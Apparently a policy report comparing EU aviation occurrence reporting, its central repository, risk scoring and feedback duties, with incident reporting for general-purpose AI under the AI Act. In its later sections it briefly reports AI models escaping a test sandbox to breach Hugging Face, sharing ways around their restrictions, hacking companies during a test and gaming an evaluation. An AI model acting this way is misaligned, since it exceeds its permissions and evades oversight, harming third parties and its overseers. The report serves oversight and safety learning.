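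However, logs make Article 16 harder to copy for AI. Its protections apply to breaches that the authorities know about only through a report, and to punishment based on what the reporter said. An AI company could read an engineer's report, find the same mistake in its logs and claim to be punishing the engineer based only on the logs. Because so much of an engineer's work leaves a record, an AI version would have to protect people who promptly report a mistake, even if the company could have found it without them.

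## Central collection and analysis, and what it has achieved in aviation

If forty pilots in ten countries misread the same chart, the chart probably needs changing, but no single airline or national authority would see all forty reports. EU aviation law therefore pools reports in one database and requires a network of analysts to study them together. The AI rules do not require the AI Office to do the same with reports on serious AI incidents.

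### From the airline's database to the European Central Repository

In the earlier example, an airline captain had a level bust on 1 March 2027. The airline must store the captain's report in its own database, which in a small company can be a simple data file. The competent authority then enters the report in the national database. Under Article 9(1) of EU Regulation 376/2014, the authority must transfer it to the European Central Repository within 30 days of that entry. If the authority enters the report on 10 March, the transfer is due by 9 April.

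The results of the airline's analysis follow later, and Article 13(9) requires the authority to add them to the European Central Repository within two months of storing them in the national database. If it stores the preliminary results on 5 April, it must add them by 5 June. If it stores the final results on 8 June, it must add those by 8 August.

Neither Article 6 nor Article 9 sets a deadline for entering a report in the national database. An authority with a backlog could therefore leave the captain's report in a queue for months and still meet the 30-day limit.

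The Regulation has a faster procedure for urgent matters. Under Article 9(3), an authority that notices something another member state may need to act on must forward it to that state as soon as possible. Suppose the captain flies for a Spanish airline and the level bust happened over Austria, on a departure route with confusing altitude limits. Spain's authority has the report, but only Austria can change the route. In its 2021 evaluation of the Regulation, the European Commission found that some authorities uploaded such reports to the repository without telling the country concerned, so that country did not know they existed.

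Member states send preliminary facts about accidents and aviation serious incidents to the repository while the investigation is still going on.

### The shared software and vocabulary

Pooling reports is of little use if each country describes the same event differently. Article 7(4) therefore requires all the databases, including those of airlines, to use standardised formats compatible with the common software, ECCAIRS, and with the ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting) taxonomy. This taxonomy is a fixed list of terms belonging to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

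One captain might report a "level bust", another an "altitude deviation", and a third might describe the same kind of event in Polish. If the staff who enter the reports choose the same term for all three, an analyst can find them with one search.

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran ECCAIRS until 2020, when EASA took over. That October, EASA released a web-based version, ECCAIRS 2, to replace software that national authorities had found difficult to use. EASA manages the platform on the Commission's behalf, according to its *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2*. ICAO has its own version for countries outside the EU, so the two systems can exchange data. The Regulation still makes the Commission responsible for the European Central Repository, but in practice EASA manages that too, according to EASA's user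 help pages.

At the end of 2019, the repository contained 2,548,578 occurrence reports. It had received 291,458 of them that year, or about 800 a day, from 31 countries and EASA.

Later figures are less complete. One chart in EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) covers about 366,000 records from 2023 and 2024, but it leaves out records with a blank risk score field, so the two-year total was higher. The ECCAIRS portal gives an undated figure of 2.3 million reports. Since that is lower than the total for 2019, it is either old or counts something different.

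### Scoring how close an event came to an accident

Hundreds of reports arrive every day, so analysts need to find the most dangerous events quickly. The legal categories do not identify these events well. In an example from EASA, a ground vehicle hits and substantially damages an aircraft, which makes the event an accident. A narrowly avoided collision in the air is only an aviation serious incident, although the risk is much higher.

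Article 7 therefore required the Commission to develop a common European risk classification scheme. The Commission had a scheme ready by the May 2017 deadline and defined it in law in October 2020 through Delegated Regulation 2020/2034. National authorities and EASA have had to use it since 1 January 2023.

The scheme combines the severity of the accident that could have happened with how close the event came to it. For the level bust, suppose that the captain's aircraft climbed towards another airliner and that the collision avoidance system told both crews what to do. An analyst would score the event roughly as follows:

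1. **Type of accident.** The analyst asks what accident would most likely have resulted if the situation had got worse. Here it is a collision in the air.
2. **Severity.** The size of the aircraft indicates how many people could have died. A collision between two airliners could kill hundreds, so the event gets the letter X, the most severe.
3. **Closeness.** The analyst looks at the barriers between the event and the collision. The crew did not follow the altitude instruction and the controller did not notice, so those barriers failed. The collision avoidance system worked, and if it had not, the crews might still have seen each other in time. Each barrier has a weight, and the barriers that held or remained determine a number. The lower the number, the closer the event came to an accident.
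4. **Score.** If the number is 3, the event's score is X3, which EASA treats as an elevated risk.

If the controller had noticed the climb immediately and turned one of the aircraft away, more barriers would have remained. The letter would still be X, but the number would be higher and the risk lower. Both aircraft landed safely, but that does not affect the score.

The organisation makes the first classification and may use a method other than the European scheme. The competent authority, or EASA for organisations it oversees, then reviews the classification, corrects it if necessary and endorses it in line with the European scheme.

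Analysts can also convert the scores into numbers and add them up for each type of accident to see whether, for example, runway collisions contribute more risk than onboard fires. EASA began these totals with data from 2023 alone and plans to extend them to cover five years.

The scores are not yet consistent. Authorities rated about one in five of the scored accidents and aviation serious incidents from 2023 and 2024 as low-risk. EASA does not expect such events to be low-risk and has asked the authorities to score more consistently. Some of the low ratings may be correct, as EASA's own example of the ground vehicle suggests. But the score "no implication to safety", which authorities gave to six accidents and almost 15,000 incidents, is hard to defend. About 87,000 other records in the same chart were still marked as pending, and EASA believes that one member state was using that label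 in an unintended way.

### How the analysis enters the European safety plan

Article 14 requires the Commission, EASA and the national authorities to analyse the repository's data together through a network of aviation safety analysts. The network began in 2011 as a voluntary group, and the Regulation later gave it a legal basis. At the time of the Commission's evaluation, it met twice a year. EASA also runs Collaborative Analysis Groups, in which industry experts study particular fields such as air traffic management, balloons or ground handling.

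Analysts sometimes miss a warning that looks obvious after a crash. According to recital 41 of the Regulation, they may fear prosecution for this. Under the recital, member states should not bring proceedings against an authority's analysts over decisions that were appropriate given what they knew at the time, although national criminal law takes precedence.

The findings feed into the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which sets out the main risks and what EASA and the member states will do about them. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) describes the steps. EASA's experts and the analysis groups first look for safety issues, which are deficiencies that affect the European aviation system and can realistically be corrected. They rank these issues in a safety risk portfolio, which becomes Volume III of the plan. They then assess the most important ones and propose actions.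 EASA consults its advisory bodies and decides which actions to include in Volume II, and its Management Board endorses the decision. Member states must consider the plan when they write their own.

A safety issue must affect more than one type of product, infrastructure, organisation, authority or member state. The confusing departure route in Austria would therefore remain a matter for Austria. If crews across Europe were missing their assigned altitudes after late changes to their instructions, the problem could become a European safety issue. Current examples include inappropriate flight control inputs by pilots, and airlines that do not properly manage recurring defects.

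In 2025 EASA tightened its criteria for safety issues, and it is now removing or rewriting issues that do not meet them. Most issues in the airports and ground handling portfolio dated from before 2021. Even a well-organised system can apparently build up a list of risks too long or too vague to act on.

Occurrence reports are only one source for this work. EASA also uses investigators' safety recommendations, its inspections of national authorities, information from foreign regulators and confidential reports from whistleblowers. The Data4Safety programme combines occurrence reports with data from flight recorders, air traffic surveillance and weather services. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* makes such big data technology a new strategic priority. With so many sources, it is difficult to tell which improvements resulted from occurrence reports.

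### What the 2021 evaluation measured

The Commission had to evaluate the Regulation after its first five years, and hired the consultancy Ramboll to study the period from 2015 to 2019. Ramboll held 39 interviews, carried out five case studies and received 99 full or partial responses to an online survey. About a third of the responses came from the national authorities that run the system, so Ramboll analysed groups of respondents separately where it considered this relevant.

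They also used interrupted time series analysis. They used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how reporting would have developed up to 2019 without the Regulation, taking account of factors such as air traffic growth. They then compared the forecast with actual reporting.

The number of reports rose well above the forecast. The repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, and its total more than doubled from about 1.13 million at the end of 2014. Reports increased in every field of aviation the rules covered.

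This is fairly good evidence that the Regulation increased reporting, because the change was large, coincided with the new rules, and would not have resulted from traffic growth alone. But the Regulation applied to every member state from the same day, so the consultants had no comparable group of EU countries without it. If something else had made people report more after 2015, the consultants' method would have led them to attribute that increase to the Regulation too.

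More reports do not necessarily give a fuller picture, because some authorities did not match up duplicate reports of the same event. Many national databases did not separate mandatory from voluntary reports, so the evaluators could not tell how many people had reported voluntarily. In the survey, 45 of 71 respondents thought the system collected, or could collect, reports of every event that endangered safety. The authorities were more satisfied than the industry with the picture of safety risks.

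The evaluation also found that reports were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the Regulation. It measured completeness by the share of reports in which each mandatory field was filled in. Completed fields make the data easier to search, but the information in them can be wrong. National authorities complained that they had to do most of their quality checks by hand.

### Costs and benefits

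The Regulation's costs are small for an industry the size of aviation. The European Commission estimated that it cost the industry about EUR 15.3 million in 2018. It cost national authorities about EUR 7.7 million a year, and they needed an average of three more full-time employees each. EASA's annual costs rose by EUR 700,000.

The Commission estimated the benefits at EUR 66.48 million for 2015 to 2019, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.14, or EUR 1.14 of benefits for every euro spent. It concluded that the benefits "clearly outweigh" the costs, which seems too confident. If the true costs were 14% higher, the benefits would no longer exceed them. Only 17 respondents completed the questionnaire on costs and benefits. The benefits estimate presumably also depends on how many accidents the Regulation prevented, which the evaluation could not establish.

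A better argument for the Regulation is that it costs little compared with a single crash of a large airliner, so it would be worth the money if it prevented even one such crash in several decades. But that argument also holds only if the reports prevent crashes.

### Whether flying became safer

The accident rate for European commercial aviation fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation entered into force. The Commission thought the Regulation had probably contributed to the fall, but said it could draw "no firm conclusions".

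The fall in the accident rate is consistent with occurrence reporting having worked, but it could also have happened without it. According to the evaluation's data, the rate had been falling continuously since 2014, but the Regulation applied only from November 2015, and analysts would then have needed time to find hazards and correct them. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft and introducing safety management systems under other EU rules.

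Better statistics would probably not settle the question, because serious accidents are so rare. In its overview of airline safety for 2024, EASA counted three fatal accidents in Europe, the most in recent years, with three deaths in more than 7.7 million flights. With numbers this small, the annual total could double or halve by chance.

It is easier to check whether authorities and companies acted on the reports, and the evaluation found no apparent improvement in analysis and follow-up. Authorities explained that the rules contain detailed instructions for collecting and processing reports but little guidance on analysing them, so staff spent most of their time on data entry. Because the workload was heavy and the meaning of "analysis" was unclear, member states took only a limited number of corrective and preventive measures. At an industry workshop, fewer than half of the participants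 said that their analyses had led to such measures, although almost all used the analyses for other purposes, such as training.

The European Commission thought the Regulation's main deficiency was that it does not make clear which authority should oversee the whole system. Some of the bodies that member states choose, such as accident investigators, often have no power to make an airline change anything.

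The evaluation found the clearest benefits of joint analysis at EU level. The network of analysts gave countries a shared overview of risks that none could have produced alone, and this influenced the European safety plan.

### Developments since the evaluation

National analysis seems to have improved since 2021. EASA, which inspects the national authorities, reported that by 2024 many member states had set up a national safety programme and a function for reporting and analysing occurrences. The most common remaining problem was poor coordination between the aviation authority and other bodies, such as investigators and the armed forces. Authorities also struggled to keep qualified inspectors, who can earn more in the industry. EASA's inspections show whether an authority has the right procedures and staff, but not whether its analysis prevents accidents.

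The Commission suggested in 2021 that the EU could merge its rules on occurrence reporting into one set, because they are spread over several laws. According to Poralla, the list of reportable events will soon have a sixth annex, for drones.

### What exists for AI incidents

Neither Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to keep incident reports in a database, describe them in standard terms or look for trends across companies. The EU database created by the Act is a register of high-risk AI systems and does not cover incidents. Signatories must include patterns from their own monitoring in a final report, but no company can see what its competitors have reported.

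As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has used the 2026 reports only to supervise individual cases. It may also compare them internally, but the law doesn't require it to.

Every report under Article 55 goes to the AI Office, which avoids one of aviation's problems, waiting for copies from 27 national databases. The Office could record all the reports it has received in a single spreadsheet. Reports on high-risk systems under Article 73 will be more scattered.

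A common vocabulary would still help officials see that a model that "gamed an evaluation" and an agent that "used an unintended route to the answer" had behaved in the same way. It would also make EU reports easier to compare with those that companies send to authorities in California or New York.

Several organisations outside the AI Office run public collections of AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes three databases as the most prominent: the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. All three filter submissions from the public and publish the results. In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched its AI Incident Monitor, which uses software to search the web for news reports about AI incidents and classify them.

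These databases are useful for finding examples, and the Code requires signatories to consult such sources. But they mostly contain incidents that someone outside the company has noticed. A monitor that relies on the news could not have recorded the takeover of DSEwiki until almost four months had passed, and it would never record a sandbox escape that the company kept to itself.

The databases are also a poor guide to trends. If entries double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, or journalists may have written about it more often. Aviation reports can also rise because people have become more willing to report, but analysts can at least compare the number of reports with the number of flights. To make a similar comparison, the AI Office would need figures on how much people use each model, which the Code's nine items do not include.

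Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database come from civil society. They doubt that databases can contribute much to learning unless industry and government also take part. They contrast the AI database with an American directory of dam incidents, which collects material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

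### Whether a few dozen reports are enough

If 5 to 15 companies report only serious harm, the AI Office may receive a few dozen reports a year. A sceptic could argue that this is too few for aviation's methods to help.

The objection is correct for statistics. When events are independent, their annual number typically varies by about its square root through chance alone. With an average of 30 reports a year, that is between five and six, or 18%, so a rise from 30 to 40 could easily be chance. With aviation's 291,458 reports, the same calculation gives about 540, which is less than 0.2%. The actual uncertainty is greater in both cases because events are not fully independent. For example, one faulty model could cause ten of the 30 AI incidents.

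Dividing the reports into categories makes the problem worse. If the 30 reports were spread evenly over the Code's four groups of events, each group would contain seven or eight. An official would learn almost nothing from a year's figures about whether cybersecurity breaches were becoming more common.

But aviation also learns from individual events, as well as from statistics. Investigators study each crash separately, and the risk classification scheme scores one event at a time. An analyst can work out which barriers failed in the captain's level bust without knowing how many others happened that year. With a few dozen reports, the AI Office could examine every case in more depth than any aviation authority could with 800 reports a day.

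The Hugging Face breach shows how this might work. An analyst could conclude from this one case that three of OpenAI's barriers had failed: its attempt to stop the models from sharing ways around their restrictions, its test environment and its monitoring. Hugging Face's own defences were the first to work. The AI Office could then ask other developers how they would detect the same behaviour.

Analysts risk reading too much into one dramatic case. Aviation guards against this, and Poralla notes that a single occurrence should not necessarily lead to a new safety issue. AI lacks aviation's long experience of investigation, and Wei and Heim describe the analysis of AI incidents as immature. The AI Office would often have to rely on the company's explanation of what went wrong.

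The severity half of the score would be the hardest to copy. People know roughly what happens when two airliners collide, and can reasonably estimate the possible deaths from the number of seats. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what an escaped AI model might do. Two analysts could agree on which barriers had failed before the Hugging Face breach but disagree about the worst likely outcome, with one expecting some stolen test answers and the other an attack on a hospital. The AI Office could start by recording only which barriers failed and which held, and add severity after it has seen more cases.

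## Feedback to reporters, industry and the public

When analysts work out why crews keep misreading a chart, the finding helps only if someone tells the crews or redraws the chart. EU aviation passes on such lessons in four ways: employers inform their staff, companies can ask for data, authorities publish yearly reviews, and EASA issues warnings and binding directives. Reports on serious AI incidents go to the AI Office, which has no duty to provide any feedback.

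### What aviation staff hear

Article 13(3) of EU Regulation 376/2014 requires organisations to regularly inform employees and contracted staff about the analysis and follow-up of occurrences that led to preventive or corrective action. In the earlier example of the dented fuselages, the ground handling company might find that its drivers could not see the aircraft's door, and respond by fitting cameras. It would then have to tell its staff, including agency workers, what it had found and changed.

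Feedback helps people avoid similar incidents and shows those who reported earlier ones that their reports made a difference. Recital 27 mentions this second effect because people are more willing to report when they get feedback.

The duty to give feedback covers only occurrences that led to some action, so a mechanic whose report led to none may never hear why and could conclude that nobody read it. People who report directly to an authority have a weaker claim to feedback, because only the recital mentions them, and it says authorities should inform them "where applicable and when possible".

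### Requests for data from the repository

Safety regulators and accident investigators in the EU have full online access to occurrence information in the European Central Repository. Others in the industry have to request it under Articles 10 and 11. Annex II lists who may ask, including manufacturers, maintenance firms, airlines, airports, air traffic services, training organisations, foreign authorities and universities that study aviation safety. Individual pilots, controllers and engineers can also apply, as can the bodies that represent them.

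Suppose a company that makes aircraft brakes has received three complaints about overheating and wants to know whether other airlines have had the same problem. It sends a form to the contact point in its member state, or to the Commission if it is based outside the EU. On the form, the company states what information it wants, why, and how it will use it.

The contact point decides whether a request for information is justified and practicable, and supplies only what the stated purpose strictly requires. A brake manufacturer, for example, could receive fairly detailed information about its own brakes, but would normally receive only aggregated or anonymised information about a competitor's. It could get more by giving a detailed written justification. Individual pilots and engineers can receive only information related to their own equipment, operations or field of activity.

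The brake company may use the data only for the purpose it stated, and it needs written consent to share them. Under the form's conditions, commercial use is prohibited, and anyone who breaks the conditions may lose access and face penalties. Information about accidents still under investigation is normally unavailable.

A contact point can arrange to regularly send a company anonymised information about its own equipment. Otherwise, requests under Article 11 mostly help people who already suspect a problem, because they have to know what to ask for. The article also sets no deadline for an answer, so a request is a poor way to learn about an urgent danger.

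### Yearly safety reviews

Article 13(11) requires each member state to publish a safety review at least once a year. The review must contain aggregated and anonymised information about the types of occurrences reported, identify trends and list the action the state has taken, so readers can check whether the state acted on a problem it described the year before. Under Article 13(12), states may also publish anonymised reports and the results of their risk analyses.

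Article 14(4) requires EASA to include the results of the joint analysis in its Annual Safety Review. Publishing the results also exposes weaknesses in the data, such as the inconsistent risk scores in the 2025 edition.

### From reported events to warnings and directives

EASA responds to urgent dangers without waiting for a yearly review. It can publish a Safety Information Bulletin, which contains recommendations, or an airworthiness directive, which is binding.

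In 2022, EASA issued a bulletin in response to interference with satellite navigation. This interference includes jamming, which blocks the signals that aircraft use to find their position, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, crews lost satellite navigation more often, and some had to change their route or destination. EASA examined information from the network of aviation safety analysts, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and open sources, and identified four affected regions, including the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean.

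On 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, EASA issued Safety Information Bulletin 2022-02. It advised airlines to prepare other ways of navigating and to make sure crews promptly reported any interference with navigation. Those reports could inform later versions of the bulletin, which EASA revised in 2023 and 2024.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Mexico to the United States suddenly pitched down, injuring several passengers. Airbus traced the probable cause to a flight control computer whose data could become corrupted during intense solar radiation. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft carried passengers again. Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft could need the work.

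EASA issued the A320 directive 29 days after a single event, and it reached airlines that had never experienced the fault. The event involved JetBlue, an American airline, so EASA probably learned of it through Airbus and the investigators rather than the European repository. The Regulation's reporting system is therefore only one source of such warnings, but the warnings show what an authority can do with a report.

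### Commitment 9 sends information upwards

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, every report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The commitment mentions users and companies that build on a model only in Measure 9.1, which covers how they can report incidents themselves. It does not require the AI Office to reply to the company, or to summarise a report or pass on its lessons to other providers, downstream developers or the public.

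Suppose two AI companies use the same sandbox software. One company's model escapes through a flaw in it and breaks into a hospital's network. The company reports this to the AI Office within five days. The second company may go on using the faulty software, because neither the first company nor the AI Office has to warn it.

The AI Office has set itself deadlines for replying to whistleblowers but not to providers that file incident reports, so whistleblowers can expect more of an answer than providers can.

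Some lessons from incidents may still become public indirectly. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. If a company had to update its Model Report because of an incident, the public summary might describe a new safeguard without mentioning the incident.

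Article 53 of the AI Act also requires providers to give downstream developers up-to-date information about a model's capabilities and limitations. A clinic's software supplier might therefore learn that a model is unreliable on drug doses, but not necessarily that someone had died. Knowing about the death would probably affect how quickly the supplier acted.

### What the AI Office shared in 2026

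The AI Office discussed incidents with the Advisory Forum, which includes commercial and non-commercial members and advises the Commission on the AI Act, on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026), the agenda included the Office's enforcement work and a "stocktaking" of developments in AI, which covered incidents, capabilities, industrial uses and the automation of AI research.

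Two days later, the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, discussed the same topics, which the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes in almost the same way. Neither account includes a named incident or a lesson that a developer could use. It is unclear whether the stocktaking drew on companies' confidential reports or only on what was already in the news.

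The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, was more closely involved. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office also briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions on 23 November.

These meetings help the Office get advice, and national officials may take some of what they hear back to their own countries. But a briefing for a few dozen people is a poor substitute for a bulletin, because an engineer at a smaller AI company who does not attend cannot learn from it that the company's test environment has a known weakness.

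Companies have had to learn some of what the AI Office expects of them from private lawyers. In December, Mätzler gave members of a professional association an analysis of the Office's first information requests, with compliance lessons for providers. The Office could have published such lessons itself without revealing any company's answers.

### What companies publish themselves

Some of the most detailed public accounts of the 2026 incidents came from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. But as Fischer and Presta point out, companies decide what to disclose, when and how.

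The first public account of the Hugging Face breach left out much of what other developers needed. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement in July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions the announcement had not answered: how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions and incentives the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

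Two OpenAI employees revealed at the Black Hat conference in August that the answer to the last question was yes. Without their talk, the AI Office would have had no duty to pass on the information, even if it had received it.

Public accounts have an advantage over confidential reports because anyone can examine them. Arnold and Llerena note that academics, critics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors helped to analyse the breach. But they warn that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. This may discourage companies from publishing future incidents.

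### Sharing between companies

AI companies can also warn each other privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

Under the agreement, engineers could spread a warning faster than a regulator would, since they can explain a problem directly to people who run similar systems. But the agreement does not give the public or downstream developers access to what the members share. Mistral AI and xAI, which both signed the Code's safety chapter, were not members when the Forum announced the agreement.

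One of the Code's recitals encourages similar arrangements. In it, signatories recognise that cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information" about systemic risks, as long as they protect sensitive details. A company that joined none would not break any commitment.

### The Paris Call and sharing between governments

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which others can still join. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, so both the company behind the July breach and its victim signed.

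Signatories of Macron's Paris Call promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power. Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during a test, did not sign, and neither did Meta or xAI.

Faster alerts had support beyond this group. French President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in talks in Paris, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI companies, had backed the idea, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The promise could become useful if the signatories agreed on who sends an alert, what it contains and how soon it must arrive. At present, a company could send a vague message two months after an incident and still claim to have kept the promise.

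Article 78(5) of the AI Act gives governments a more formal way to share information. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision, because the AI Office will receive reports that could also help protect Americans. They note that some American state laws restrict what state agencies can share, which would make it harder to send information to the EU.

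Such exchanges seem necessary because an American company's model can break into a European company from a server anywhere. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to happen again, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report. But Article 78(5) permits sharing but does not require it, and it covers only regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced public bodies in testing advanced models, might not qualify because it does not enforce regulation.

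### Objections to passing on lessons

Because there are only 5 to 15 providers, removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. If the AI Office announced that a model had escaped during a test of its hacking ability, readers might be able to narrow the developer down to two or three companies. Many useful summaries of AI incidents would not meet aviation's definition of anonymisation, which requires removing any detail from which someone could infer who was involved.

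The Office could wait until it had several similar cases and describe them together, but with a few dozen reports a year, that might take too long. Often it would do better to describe the hazard without the event. For example, it could warn that a certain sandbox program lets models reach the internet, without saying that anyone's model has done so.

Complete anonymity may also be the wrong aim. EASA's A320 directive named the aircraft and the faulty computer, because airlines could not have acted on it otherwise. Aviation protects the crew that reports a fault much more than it protects the manufacturer. Similarly, a hospital needs to know which model gives dangerous dosing advice, but not which engineer missed the problem.

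Security is a more serious concern, since attackers can learn a technique from a detailed warning about it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, where sharing is critical to learning, and security vulnerabilities, where it carries risks. To limit these risks, software companies usually tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public.

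That solution works less well for AI. Developers can often patch ordinary software, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety incidents are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. If a way of phrasing a request gets past the safeguards of every major model, publishing it may never be safe. The AI Office could still send the details confidentially to the affected providers and tell everyone else only what to watch for.

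Intense competition between AI developers is another obstacle, because an incident report might reveal what an unreleased model can do or how its developer tests it.

Aviation's rules on repository data let manufacturers learn from each other's problems without handing over the full reports. The AI Office could similarly limit what a competitor receives and forbid commercial use. According to Wei and Heim, access to information makes companies more willing to take part in American accident investigations. AI developers would probably resent mandatory reporting less if they also learned about other developers' incidents.

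The last difficulty is competition law, which Wei and Heim list among the questions policymakers should clarify. EU law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can count as such an agreement. Two developers could probably discuss how a model had escaped without breaking this law, but also discussing when to release their next models would be riskier.

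This is a reason to send lessons through the AI Office. Officials could remove information about prices, customers and release plans before passing on a warning, and the companies would not have to deal with each other directly. The Commission also enforces EU competition law, so it is well placed to explain which exchanges of safety information it considers acceptable.

### Proposals for a feedback duty

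Arnold and Llerena come closest to proposing a system of alerts. They want governments to have the power to send information from incident reports to the public and to vulnerable companies, where appropriate. They accept that this could reveal dangerous details or intellectual property, but argue that public scrutiny is valuable. Since most of the cost is in collecting the information, they think governments should share it with those who can use it and keep it confidential. Their proposal is mainly about American law, and it would allow governments to inform people without requiring them to.

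Wei and Heim focus on getting each report to the right people. They describe multi-level systems in other industries, where local bodies deal with minor incidents and pass on only the lessons that others can use. They also suggest that AI companies adopt a standard format so they can share reports with each other.

In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter proposed something closer to an airworthiness directive. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continuously as circumstances changed. After the Hugging Face breach, an emergency update could have required every signatory to check whether its models were exchanging ways to get around their restrictions.

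The campaign groups behind the open letter that Uuk describes also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

These proposals stop short of a general duty on the AI Office to report back. Aviation law offers models for most of its parts:

| What the AI Office could send back | Model in aviation | Related proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to the company that reported | Feedback to people who report directly to an authority (Recital 27) | None of those above |
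| A prompt alert to other providers and exposed companies | Warnings from one member state to another (Article 9(3)); EASA's bulletins | A power to inform the public and vulnerable companies (Arnold and Llerena) |
| Incident data for downstream developers and researchers who ask | Requests for repository data (Articles 10 and 11) | Getting information to the people who need it (Wei and Heim) |
| A yearly public review | National safety reviews (Article 13(11)) | Informing the public where appropriate (Arnold and Llerena) |
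| A new requirement for every signatory | Airworthiness directives | Emergency updates to the Code (the chairs) |

The alert would be the most valuable part because it could stop the same failure from happening at a second company. It would also be the hardest to write, since officials would have to judge quickly what other developers needed to know and what might help an attacker. A yearly review would be much easier to write. The public would learn more than it can now from even a few pages giving the number of reports in each of the Code's four groups, the main causes and the Office's response. If a group contained only one or two reports, the Office could combine it with another.

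Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to make these duties binding on the AI Office. But the Office could adopt them voluntarily now, as it did with response times for whistleblowers. Measure 9.1 already requires signatories to review public sources such as incident databases, so a published bulletin would have readers.
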